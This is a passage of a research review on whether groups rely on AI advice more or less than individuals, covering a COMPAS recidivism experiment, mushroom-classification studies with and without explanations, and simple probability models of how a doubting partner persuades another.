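Discussion also did little to help people understand the AI. Participants rated how strongly each of the eight details influenced COMPAS's predictions, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the details' actual relationship to the predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match. The average was 0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for group members, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants had almost no idea what the advice was based on, whether they worked alone or in a group.

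### Accuracy for Black and White defendants

Among the test defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted that 44.4% of Black defendants and 11.1% of White defendants would reoffend. Because groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, one might expect their decisions to be less fair.

Groups were fairer than individuals on one measure, the gap in accuracy between Black and White defendants. Individuals were correct for 48.4% of Black defendants and 62.4% of White defendants, a gap of 14 points. Groups were correct for 56.9% and 58.7%, a gap of less than 2 points. The gap shrank mostly because groups were more accurate for Black defendants, but about 4 points of the reduction came from lower accuracy for White defendants.

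The other measures of fairness showed no reliable difference. Groups, like individuals, were more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants than for White defendants. Of the three main fairness measures the researchers had chosen, only the accuracy gap reached significance (p = 0.028). It would not have done so after a standard correction for testing three measures, so the finding is suggestive at best.

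*Better Together?* (2025) provides some related evidence from a field experiment at a child protection agency. Teams of mostly four to six workers used an algorithm when deciding which cases to investigate. On some measures, equity improved more in larger teams. But the agency may not have assigned workers to large and small teams at random, and because state law required teams, there were no individual decision-makers to compare them with.

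### Groups whose members judged differently

Chiang and colleagues also examined whether groups relied less on the AI when their members judged cases in different ways. They used the predictions participants had made without AI to measure how strongly each person linked reoffending to a defendant's race and to the seriousness of the charge. They called a group highly diverse if even its two most similar members had opposing patterns of belief.

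The 13 highly diverse groups agreed with the AI in 60% of cases, the same rate as individuals, while the other 79 groups agreed in 75% (p = 0.033). But the diverse groups were not reliably more accurate. When an AI is right only slightly more than half the time, following it less often does very little for a group's accuracy unless the group also gets better at choosing when to follow it.

The definition of diversity makes this result hard to interpret. A pair counts as highly diverse if its two members hold opposing beliefs, but in a group of three, every member must differ from both of the others. If people's beliefs were spread evenly in all directions, half of all pairs would count as highly diverse but only one in 16 groups of three would. Comparing groups by diversity may therefore partly mean comparing pairs with groups of three. If so, the result would count against the tiebreaker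 calculation, which predicts that pairs follow the AI more.

Thirteen groups are also very few. Each group judged six defendants, two of whom had the same profile except for race. The highly diverse groups tended to see the Black defendant in this pair as less likely to reoffend. This amounts to a net difference of three groups, though it looks large when expressed as 0.231 on a scale where 1 would mean that every group did this.

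### Strangers, dropouts and a task with no visible errors

How the researchers formed groups may have affected the comparison. If someone waited more than five minutes for teammates, the software moved them to the individual condition, and 22 of the 93 individuals were moved this way. The software also removed group members who did nothing for more than two minutes, which is one reason so many groups of three became pairs. The people who stayed may have been more attentive than those who left, or more willing to agree and move on. The final individuals and group members had been about equally accurate, and equally reliant on the AI, in the practice cases, which eases this concern.

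The participants were also anonymous strangers who had no expertise and would never meet again. A correct answer earned at most 40 cents, so someone with a weak objection had little reason to press it. Claims handlers know more about their cases and may have to defend a verdict later, so they might argue longer. But they also have managers and reputations, and a junior handler may find it harder to contradict a senior colleague than a stranger represented by a cartoon animal.

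The choice of task probably matters more than either of these. A group gains most when one member can see that an answer is wrong and show the others why. A defendant's profile rarely allows this, because two people with the same record can later behave differently. On 80% of the defendants in the pilot study, at least a fifth of people disagreed with the majority. Group members would therefore often have disagreed with no way to show who was right, and the AI's answer is an easy way to settle such a disagreement.

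### Later experiments

Research on human advice had suggested the opposite. Pairs who made an estimate and then saw another person's gave that advice about two thirds as much weight as individuals did, and were more confident in their first estimates. But those pairs had already committed to an answer, while the groups in the recidivism experiment saw the AI's prediction before discussing anything.

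The timing of advice seems to matter for teams. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, found in two laboratory experiments that when an algorithm's advice came early, teams adopted it more readily and put less effort into working out together how the facts of a case related to its outcome. Early advice improved decisions overall but made them worse when the algorithm was poor. The recidivism groups received weak advice at the start, which by this account is the worst combination.

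Teams that answer first may hold on to their answers too firmly. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams could change their answers after seeing advice from two AIs. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct advice in 64.5% of cases. An AI that agrees with a group can therefore keep it from correcting a mistake, much as members of the recidivism groups cited COMPAS in support of their views.

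Quiz teams rarely gave up a correct answer. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose to just over 10%. This figure cannot be compared with the 68% in the recidivism experiment, because the quiz study counts over-reliance only when a team abandons a correct answer. The quiz study also had no individuals to compare with the teams.

The clearest conflicting result is from *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, in which Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) concluded that groups relied less on AI than individuals did. Students solved logic puzzles in person and gave their own answers before they saw the AI's. A student who solves a logic puzzle can usually prove the answer to the others, so the group doesn't need the AI to settle a disagreement. However, the experiment had only six groups, and it differs from the recidivism study in too many ways to show which difference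 explains the conflicting results.

The original team still treats over-reliance by groups as a problem to solve. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) added a language model that argued against the advice or the majority, but they did not retest whether groups over-rely more than individuals. That difference may also depend on whether the advice comes with an explanation, since it reversed in an experiment on mushrooms where researchers added explanations.

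## Pairs and individuals with and without explanations: the mushroom experiment

The groups in the recidivism experiment weren't told why COMPAS made its predictions, so nobody could tell whether explanations would have changed how they used them. Regina de Brito Duarte, a doctoral student at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, and her colleagues asked people to judge, alone or in pairs, whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous, using AI advice that came with or without an explanation. Pairs followed wrong advice more often than individuals did when it came without an explanation, and less often when it came with one.

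The full paper is *The Amplifying Effect of Explainability in AI-assisted Decision-making in Groups* (2025). Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese database of researchers' CVs, lists it under de Brito Duarte, Mónica Costa Abreu, Joana Campos and Ana Paiva. INESC-ID (2025), the research institute where three of them work, reports that they presented it in Yokohama at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

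The description below is based on two short accounts of the experiment. *Explainable AI as a Crucial Factor for Improving Human-AI Decision-Making Processes*, a 2024 summary of de Brito Duarte's doctoral research, calls the results preliminary. The other account is her talk *On the Impacts of AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Why We Should Care*. Both give the direction of the results but no rates or statistical tests. They also omit the number of participants, the AI's accuracy, the form of the explanation and how the two members of a pair reached agreement.

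### A first answer, then the advice

Participants saw a mushroom's characteristics and judged whether it was edible or poisonous. They saw an AI recommendation on a later page, with or without an explanation, and decided again.

This is the two-step procedure that Schemmer and colleagues borrowed from research on human advisers. It is especially useful with pairs. If two people settle on an answer before they see the advice, they have already had a chance to influence each other, so a later change is probably a response to the advice. The recidivism experiment could not separate the effect of the advice from people's influence on each other.

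Without explanations, the mushroom pairs followed wrong advice more than individuals did, even though they had answered before seeing it. This is surprising because, in the earlier research on human advice, pairs who had already made an estimate gave another person's opinion less weight than individuals did. Seeing COMPAS's predictions early is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the recidivism groups relied on them so heavily.

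### What the reversal implies

Write o₁ and o₂ for the over-reliance of individuals and pairs without explanations, and o₁′ and o₂′ for their over-reliance with explanations. De Brito Duarte reports that o₂ > o₁ and o₂′ < o₁′. It follows that:

o₂ − o₂′ > o₁ − o₁′

Explanations therefore lowered over-reliance more in pairs than in individuals, which is the amplifying effect in the paper's title. But the reversal doesn't show whether explanations helped individuals at all, since it is consistent with every row of this invented table.

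| Invented case | Individuals, no explanation | Individuals, explanation | Pairs, no explanation | Pairs, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations help individuals a little | 50% | 45% | 60% | 35% |
| Explanations do nothing for individuals | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Explanations harm individuals | 50% | 55% | 60% | 45% |

De Brito Duarte writes that explanations had a "more pronounced" impact in pairs, which is true of all three rows. A company whose staff decide alone would want to know which row is closest to the truth, because if it is the third, the company would do better without explanations.

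The reversal also has an implication for how pairs settle disagreements. Suppose that each member, after seeing wrong advice, is inclined to follow it with probability o, independently of the other. When only one of them wants to reject it, that person prevails with probability q. Then:

pair over-reliance = o² + 2o(1 − o)(1 − q)

This is higher than o when q is below one half and lower when q is above one half, however often individuals follow wrong advice. If individuals follow half of the wrong advice, pairs follow 60% of it when the doubter prevails 30% of the time and 40% when the doubter prevails 70% of the time. On these assumptions, people who doubted a wrong recommendation usually persuaded their partner when it came with an explanation and usually gave in when it didn't.

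Real partners don't form their views independently. De Brito Duarte suspects that two people given a recommendation without an explanation try to work out why the AI made it and end up arguing for it. A pair could then follow advice that both members would have rejected alone, which the formula does not account for.

### Correct advice and decision time

Neither account covers what pairs did with correct advice, so it is unclear whether explanations made them better at judging the advice or just more sceptical of it. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and explanations cut pairs' over-reliance from 60% to 35%, as in the first row of the table. By the accuracy formula, that raises their accuracy by 5 percentage points. If explanations also made pairs reject correct advice more often, a 6.25-point rise in under-reliance would cancel that gain.

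Neither account reports decision times, trust or confidence. In the talk, de Brito Duarte said that pairs with explanations were "much more quicker" to detect incorrect recommendations, but this seems to mean that they noticed errors more readily. A pair could spot an error early and still take longer to decide, because both people have to read the explanation and discuss it.

The missing sample size matters too, because a difference between two effects is harder to estimate than either effect alone. In each row of the invented table, explanations lower over-reliance by 20 points more in pairs than in individuals. Suppose the experiment had 50 individuals and 50 pairs in each explanation condition, 300 people in all, and over-reliance had a standard deviation of 30 points among both individuals and pairs. The margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 17 points. With half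 as many people, it would be about 24 points, so chance alone could plausibly produce a 20-point difference.

### How people judge mushrooms alone

De Brito Duarte had already run a mushroom experiment with people who decide alone, and it has full results. In *AI Trust* (2023), De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues analysed the choices of 211 people in an online game. Players tried to eat as many mushrooms as possible without eating a poisonous one. For each mushroom, they saw a cartoon picture, eight characteristics such as its odour, cap colour and gill size, and the AI's advice to eat or avoid it. After each choice, the game showed whether it was a good one.

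Everyone played two games of 12 mushrooms, one with a good AI and one with a poor AI, and the order varied. The good AI was a decision tree, a model that classifies a case through a series of simple questions, and it classified 96% of test mushrooms correctly. The researchers trained the poor AI, a second tree, on data in which they had switched the labels of 30% of the mushrooms, and it was right 60% of the time.

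The researchers randomly assigned players to see no explanation, feature importance produced with a method called LIME, or counterfactuals produced with a method called DICE. The counterfactuals were slightly altered mushrooms that would have received the opposite advice.

| | Feature importance | Counterfactuals | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the good AI | 93% | 84% | 84% |
| Followed the poor AI | 75% | 81% | 84% |
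| Rated trust in the AI (0 to 7) | 4.98 | 4.60 | 4.50 |
| Rated understanding of the AI (0 to 7) | 4.70 | 3.99 | 4.00 |

Players without explanations followed the two AIs equally often, even though one made about ten times as many mistakes as the other and the game gave feedback on every choice. They were probably aware of the difference, since players across all conditions gave the good AI a trust rating of 5.34 and the poor one 4.05.

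Players shown feature importance followed the good AI 18 percentage points more often than the poor one. Averaged over both games, they followed advice 84% of the time, the same as players without explanations, so the explanations shifted reliance from the poor AI to the good one without changing the total. This interaction between explanation and AI quality was large and statistically significant (p < 0.001). De Brito Duarte and colleagues suggest that feature importance made the poor AI's uncertainty visible. Counterfactuals made little difference, perhaps because novices don't know enough about mushrooms to learn much from seeing an altered mushroom.

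The questionnaire results look less favourable. Players who saw feature importance rated the AI as more trustworthy, whether it was good or poor. De Brito Duarte and colleagues therefore warned that explanations may lead people to over-rely on a poor system, and the 2024 summary repeats the warning. But the warning is based on the players' ratings and conflicts with their behaviour, since they followed the poor AI less often than anyone else did. The increase in rated trust was also modest, and a second measure, a single direct question about trust, showed no reliable difference between the conditions (p = 0.10).

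In another comparison, some players' characters died after eating a second poisonous mushroom, while others' fell ill only after eating three. With the poor AI, players facing the higher stakes gave a lower trust rating (3.68 versus 4.41) and were less willing to let the AI make the next decision for them, but they followed its advice about as often (79% of the time versus 81%). Trust ratings from pairs would therefore be a poor measure of how much they actually over-rely on the AI.

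The 2023 figures are also limited because they combine agreement with correct and wrong advice. If the poor AI was as accurate in the game as in testing, 40% of its recommendations were wrong. The fall in agreement from 84% to 75% could then mean that over-reliance fell by 22.5 points, which would have raised accuracy by 9 points, or that agreement with correct advice fell by 15 points, which would have lowered accuracy by 9 points. The actual change in accuracy could be anywhere between these two values.

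The result for the good AI is easier to interpret because only about 4% of its recommendations were wrong. Most of the 9-point rise in agreement must therefore have come from players accepting more correct advice. On the same assumption, under-reliance was between 12.5% and 17% without explanations and between 3% and 7% with feature importance. In this task, an explanation reduced under-reliance for people deciding alone. The pairs experiment might have found the same reduction for pairs, or found that discussion interfered with it.

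It is also debatable whether following the poor AI was a mistake. De Brito Duarte and colleagues question whether an accuracy of 60% makes an AI untrustworthy. Nobody played without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether novices would have done better without it.

### Whether explanations do less for individuals

The 2023 results suggest that explanations help people who judge mushrooms alone. Another online experiment suggests the same. Its 410 participants went on a virtual mushroom hunt with an app that classified pictures of mushrooms. Some also saw explanations, which included example mushrooms and an indication of what had most influenced the AI's answer. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations in AI-assisted decisions, reports that explanations improved accuracy on this task. Some methods of explanation may work better than others, but *Reassuring, Misleading,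 Debunking*, which compared several using a mushroom-hunting task, states that it was still unclear which were most effective.

Some explanations have also helped individuals considerably in tasks other than the mushroom one, such as the highlighted line in the hard mazes. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed an experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. Schemmer and colleagues' experiment also used hotel reviews, and according to *Explain To Decide*, explanations there reduced under-reliance without changing how much people trusted the AI.

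In other tasks, explanations made people deciding alone follow wrong advice more often or made no clear difference. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged the quality of tutors' responses, and written reasoning from the AI reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. De Brito Duarte also described an experiment in which medical students worked through two clinical cases. Students with AI advice scored higher than those without it, and they relied on the advice much more when it came with explanations.

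An explanation can also improve decisions without making people less likely to follow the AI's errors. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions. Those who saw a visual explanation of the AI's bias made significantly fairer decisions than those who had unexplained advice or none. But the explanation did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and it made the software harder to use.

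So the claim that explanations help individuals less than pairs holds only within the mushroom experiment, and only for wrong advice. In other experiments, explanations have had large, small and harmful effects on people deciding alone, depending on the task and the kind of explanation. None of those experiments included pairs, so they can't show whether discussion would have amplified the effect. Comparing them with the mushroom experiment would mix up the effect of group size with the effects of everything else that differed.

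Players in the 2023 game saw the advice from the start, whereas people in the later experiment gave their own answer first. Someone who has already called a mushroom edible may read an explanation mainly to defend that answer. If explanations had little effect on individuals in the later experiment, that might be because they had already answered rather than because they worked alone.

Individuals may also benefit from explanations by using them to argue with themselves. *Better Together?* (2024), an interview study that shares its main title with the child protection experiment, gave novices explanations of a public AI system and asked them to discuss how it should be used. Twelve people worked alone, and the others worked in eight groups. The groups used the explanations to build a shared understanding and exchange arguments, although some of them collaborated badly. The people working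 alone argued with themselves, changed some of their decisions and became more confident, but this does not show that they became more accurate. Participants had no wrong recommendations to catch, so the study does not show whether arguing with oneself protects against over-reliance as well as a partner does.

### Novices, pairs and mushrooms

The mushroom pairs had little expertise, and it is hard to predict how experts would differ. In *AI Knows Best?*, novices followed the AI more readily than people with more experience. This made the novices more accurate overall but also more likely to accept wrong advice. Experienced claims handlers might need an explanation less, since they can think of reasons for or against a recommendation themselves. They might also benefit more from one. De Brito Duarte and colleagues note that counterfactuals, which did not help novices, may suit people who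 know the subject.

Pairs are also unusual groups because they can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. In a group of three, someone who spots a flaw in the explanation may have to convince two people who already agree with each other. An explanation that usually lets a doubter persuade one partner might not be enough to overturn a majority, so the result for pairs may not hold for groups of three.

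Mushrooms may be an especially good subject for this kind of discussion. When de Brito Duarte and colleagues built the AI for the 2023 game, they found that odour was by far the best guide to whether a mushroom was edible, while cap colour and gill colour, which people commonly think matter, were of little use. If the explanations in the pairs experiment were similar, two people arguing about colour could have learned from them that they should be discussing smell. No detail in a defendant's profile comes close to settling whether the defendant will reoffend, so an explanation of COMPAS's prediction might have given the recidivism groups more to discuss without helping them find its mistakes.

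## Why discussion could make an explanation more useful

In the mushroom experiment, explanations lowered over-reliance more for pairs than for individuals. Research on how groups solve problems without AI suggests a possible reason. Groups do best when a member who has the right answer can prove it to the others, and the AI's explanation may supply that proof.

Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis developed this idea in a 1986 study of groups that solved mathematical problems. People can demonstrate that an answer to an equation is correct, so one member who finds it can usually convince everyone else. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". On matters of judgment, such as choosing between job candidates, the view with the most supporters tends to prevail.

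An answer is demonstrable, in this sense, when:

- group members share a language or a set of rules for the problem;
- they have enough information to solve it;
- members who can't solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution;
- the member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

Recidivism prediction fails the second condition, which may be why some of the recidivism groups used the AI's answer as a tiebreaker.

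### How often one person persuades the rest

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 98 students a short logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say there is no way to know. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

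The students answered the puzzle alone and then discussed it in groups of three to five. Only 22% solved it alone, but 14 of the 22 groups in the analysis solved it. All 11 groups that contained a solver adopted the right answer, and in five of them a single solver convinced people who all agreed on a different answer. This result depends partly on excluding one group, which had a solver but objected that a widower, for example, might be neither married nor unmarried.

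The solvers didn't persuade their groups just by sounding sure, because in four of the 11 groups someone else was the most confident. Confidence mattered more in an earlier experiment that Trouche and colleagues describe, in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right gave that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong.

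Groups with a member who has solved the problem also reach the right answer more reliably on some problems than on others. When Trouche and colleagues gave three arithmetic problems to groups of 10-year-olds, the groups that included a solver got the right answer 6 out of 6 times on one problem, 8 out of 9 on another and 8 out of 13 on the third.

Researchers know less about what solvers do during the discussion. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few studies have observed groups directly, so it is unclear how often solvers demonstrate their solutions. According to Trouche and colleagues, the same research found that people who alone had the right answer sometimes withheld it if they weren't confident.

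### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's advice. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard computational problem, which may take very long to find but is quick to check. The highlighted line in the maze experiments worked this way.

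To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by task and type of explanation. In five, people could use the explanation to verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with the AI did not do better than both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

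The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already published, and it is easy to decide that an explanation was checkable after learning that it worked. One classification looks doubtful. They counted written arguments for LSAT answers as impossible to verify, but Cohen and colleagues later found that an AI's rationale on such questions probably reduced both kinds of mistake.

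Fok and Weld connect their theory with demonstrability. Both depend on whether people who did not find an answer can still recognise that it is right. If they can, an explanation could help a group in a way that it can't help an individual. Suppose the AI marks a claim as fraudulent and the explanation is that the customer bought the policy three weeks before the fire. One handler notices that the customer only renewed the policy on that date and has held it for ten years. The handler can show a colleague the line in the file. Without the explanation, the same handler might have had only a vague feeling that the claim was genuine, which is much harder to defend against a colleague who agrees with the AI.

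Discussion may also make a good argument more persuasive than it would be in writing. In several of Trouche and colleagues' experiments, people who had given a wrong answer read one written argument for the right one, and between 42% and 49% of them changed their minds. In the group experiment, people who had solved the problem convinced everyone else in their groups. The participants and procedures differed, so the gap may not be due to discussion, but unlike a printed explanation, a person can rephrase an argument or answer an objection.

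However, an explanation also gives arguments to the person who wants to follow the AI. iStart reports that in the experiment on screening submissions for MIT Solve, written rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject ideas, including some that the expert panel would have kept. If two evaluators had discussed a submission, both would have had the rationale, and the one who agreed with it could have read it out.

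### A model of two people

A variant of the formula for mushroom partners separates noticing an error from persuading a partner. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Each person independently spots wrong advice with probability d, and someone who is alone in spotting it persuades the other with probability s. The pair then rejects wrong advice with probability:

d² + 2d(1 − d)s

As with the mushroom partners, a pair does better than an individual only if, when just one member doubts the advice, the doubter prevails more than half the time. If an individual rejects the advice with probability d and a lone doubter prevails with probability s, the pair's rejection rate minus the individual's is d(1 − d)(2s − 1), which is zero when s = 1/2.

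The table shows what happens if an explanation raises d from 0.3 to 0.4, raises s from 0.2 to 0.7, or does both.

| Effect of the explanation | d | s | Over-reliance, individuals | Over-reliance, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Errors are easier to spot | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Doubters are more persuasive | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

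The first and last rows reproduce the reversal in the mushroom experiment. Most of the improvement for pairs comes from persuasion. In the third row, the explanation has no effect on individuals but cuts pairs' over-reliance by 21 points. Researchers who tested only people deciding alone would conclude that such an explanation was useless.

The tiebreaker calculation for the recidivism pairs corresponds to s = 0, where a lone doubter always gives in. With d = 0.3, over-reliance would be 0.91. If a lone doubter always prevailed (s = 1), over-reliance would be 0.49.

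In a group of three, a lone doubter has to persuade two people, but two doubters can outvote the third. If two doubters always prevail and d = 0.3, a group of three beats an individual as long as lone doubters win at least 19% of the time. But two doubters may not always prevail. In *Group deliberation*, Collins describes a 1938 experiment in which groups answered correctly 79% of the time when most of their members knew the answer. If two doubters prevailed at that rate, lone doubters would have to win about 28% of the time. The threshold is lower than for pairs, but a lone doubter may also find it harder to reach.

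The model leaves out the possibility that people find an error by talking. Three of the 11 student groups without a solver worked out the puzzle together, as did 9 of 37 such groups of children. If pairs in which neither member has spotted the error find it through discussion a quarter of the time, over-reliance in the last row of the table falls from 0.50 to 0.41. Discussion can also lead two doubters to follow the advice, as may have happened in the mushroom pairs without explanations.

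### Correct advice

The same reasoning applies when the AI is right. Suppose each person mistakenly doubts correct advice with probability e, and a lone doubter prevails with probability t. The pair's under-reliance is:

e² + 2e(1 − e)t

Now the pair does better than an individual only if lone doubters win less than half the time. An explanation can reduce under-reliance by preventing mistaken doubts, which lowers e, or by helping the other person answer them, which lowers t. An explanation that does neither leaves under-reliance unchanged, even if it makes wrong advice easy to spot.

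Under-reliance could also rise. If an explanation gives doubters more to say whether or not they are right, t may increase along with s. Suppose that between the first and last rows of the table, t also rises from 0.2 to 0.7 while e stays at 0.3. Over-reliance falls by 32 points, but under-reliance rises from 17% to 38%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the pair's overall accuracy rises by 6.4 percentage points from cases where the advice is wrong and falls by 16.8 from cases where it is correct, a net loss of about 10 points. Someone who measured only over-reliance would conclude that the explanation had helped a lot.

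So the explanation has to help people who are right more than people who are wrong. When Trouche and colleagues tested people on logic problems, many with the wrong answer changed their minds after reading an argument for the right one, but almost nobody with the right answer changed their mind after reading an argument for the wrong one. In one test, 41 of 83 people gave up a wrong answer and none of 20 gave up a right one. There is less reason to expect good arguments to win on matters of judgment, because neither person can show that the other is mistaken.

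Even an explanation that people can check may expose wrong advice better than it confirms correct advice. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI draws a line through a maze to show that a route exists, but the line crosses a wall. The line doesn't prove that there is a route, but there may still be one that the AI didn't draw. People can therefore reject correct advice because the reason given for it is bad. Cabitza (2024) calls this the less studied half of an "Explainability Paradox". In the other half, a plausible explanation leads people to accept wrong advice.

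The two handlers could easily reject good advice because its explanation is wrong. If the policy date turns out to be a renewal date, the AI's reason is worthless, but the claim may still be fraudulent for another reason in the file. The handler who found the error has a strong argument against the explanation, and the other may mistake it for an argument against the advice. To avoid this mistake, they would have to judge the claim again from scratch, so the advice would save them no effort.

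### Two people who read the same explanation

The model assumes that the two people spot errors independently. Real partners see the same case, advice and explanation, so an error that one of them misses is likely to escape the other too. If the correlation between them is ρ, the pair rejects wrong advice with probability:

d + d(1 − d)(1 − ρ)(2s − 1)

The threshold is still s = 1/2, but the difference between pairs and individuals shrinks. With ρ = 0.5, pairs' over-reliance in the table would fall by 21 points instead of 32, from 0.76 without an explanation to 0.55 with one. If ρ = 1, the second person adds nothing.

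Agreement between partners is then weak evidence that they are right, and people may not realise how weak. Kong, Lyu and colleagues modelled a related mistake in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026). In their model, a person and an AI each have some evidence about a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. One of the researchers compares an AI that repeats what a person already thinks to an echo chamber (*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, press release, WebWire, November 30, 2026).

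The model also includes trust, β, which is the weight people put on the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount. A person who ignores the overlap completely does worse with the AI than without it if λ > 1 − β/2 and the AI is weak enough. For example, if β = 1 and the AI shares 90% of its evidence with the person, the AI's evidence must be at least 80% as informative as the person's own before it helps. Below that level, double counting does more harm than the small amount of new evidence does good. The harm is usually small. By the model's formula, a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone would be right 75.2% of the time with an AI whose evidence is 40% as informative as their own.

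Double counting could be more damaging in a pair, because both members have already taken the AI's answer into account when they compare views. Suppose fraudulent and genuine claims are equally common, and an AI that is right 80% of the time calls a claim fraudulent. The odds of fraud are then 4 to 1. Each of two handlers knows a different fact that is three times as likely if the claim is genuine, so each puts the odds of fraud at 4 to 3, and they agree that the claim is fraudulent. If they treat each other's view as an independent opinion, they will multiply the odds and become more confident, at 16 to 9. Counting the AI's answer only once gives the correct odds of 4 to 9, which means there is a 69% chance that the claim is genuine.

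The handlers would discover this if they exchanged facts instead of verdicts. An explanation could encourage that by listing what the AI considered. Each handler could then see that the AI took no account of the fact they know, and would have a reason to mention it. But if the explanation highlights a detail that both have already noticed, they may spend the discussion on it and never get to the rest. The best argument for combining explanations with discussion may be that two handlers who each followed the wrong advice alone could still reject it together. Kong and colleagues did not test this, as they studied no groups.

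Their data also don't show that double counting is a large problem in practice. They reanalysed ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two older AI models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight, and those who worked with GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone (85.1% versus 88.4%). The overlap was small, at an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The data ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely, but could not show how much of it they noticed.

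In this experiment, people lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by counting evidence twice. Other research finds more neglect of overlapping information. A researcher interviewed by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's. The ChatBench estimates of overlap ranged from almost none in moral reasoning to about 20% in mathematics. The overlap is probably far greater between two colleagues with the same training who read the same file and the same explanation.

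### Other possible reasons

Persuasion aside, pairs might gain more from explanations because two people pay more attention than one. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, a study of how children choose to solve problems, notes that discussion can ease the load on each person and let a group process more information. Two readers also have more chances to notice a flaw in an explanation. But more attention can't be the whole answer, because in the mushroom study, pairs without explanations followed wrong advice more often than individuals did.

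People may also think harder if they expect to justify themselves aloud. A handler who has to tell a colleague why a claim is fraudulent may notice while explaining that the AI's reason makes no sense. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on group decisions, emphasises how discussion helps listeners. Arguing for and against opinions lets members assess the evidence behind each one, and a well-argued opinion generally sways them more than a confident one.

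Third, discussion may make people more cautious. Two people who discuss an explanation may find something they dislike in it and reject the AI's advice just to be safe. In the mushroom task, where eating a poisonous mushroom is much worse than leaving an edible one, this caution would look like good judgment whenever the AI wrongly called a mushroom edible.

An experimenter could distinguish these accounts by asking both partners for a private answer after they read the explanation but before they talk. The private answers would give d and e, and the joint decisions would show how often lone doubters prevail. If the benefit came from attention alone, two people who read the explanation separately should catch about as many errors between them as two people who talk. If it came from having to justify a decision, individuals who must explain their choice to a silent listener should also improve.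 If it came from caution, pairs should also reject more correct advice, especially advice that a mushroom is safe to eat.

Pairs may also reject correct advice because working together makes them overconfident. In *The cost of collaboration*, Minson and Mueller argue that judging jointly itself leads pairs to discount other people's advice. *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this research on 252 people, attributes the effect to greater confidence in joint judgments. If this is why pairs under-rely on AI, a better explanation might not help much, because they would feel no need to consult it. However, the mushroom pairs over-relied on AI when they had no explanations, which counts against this account.

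Pairs may also be right to give outside advice less weight. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2013) made this reply in *Groups weight outside information less than individuals do because they should*. The MIT team's model shows how it could be true of AI advice. Kong and colleagues, like the team's earlier paper *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), treat evidence as a pool from which the person and the AI each draw. The more of the pool people already hold, the more of the AI's evidence they already have. Suppose there are 100 equally useful pieces of evidence and the AI has a random 40 of them. The model's ideal weight on the AI, relative to people's own evidence, is 1.17 for someone who has 30 pieces but 0.83 for a pair who have 50 between them.

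A pair may therefore be right to trust the AI less than an individual does, if the partners have pooled different evidence. If both partners have the same 30 pieces of evidence, they should give the AI as much weight as one person would, however confident they feel.

### Explanations in conversation

All this assumes that people read an explanation as carefully in a group as they would alone, which may not be true. In *Better Together?*, the interview study by Schmude and colleagues, novices worked alone or in groups to complete several tasks and decide whether Austria's employment agency should deploy an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment. To do this, they could consult 36 short explanations, written as questions and answers about the system's data, its workings, how officials would use it and its wider context.

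The individuals examined the explanations in more depth than the groups and performed better on the tasks, although they missed having someone to talk to. The study had few participants, and they were deliberating about an AI system rather than using its advice on particular cases. But if the same happened with AI advice, discussion would lower each person's chance of spotting an error. In the model, a pair with s = 0.7 loses its advantage over an individual with d = 0.4 if each partner's d falls to 0.31.

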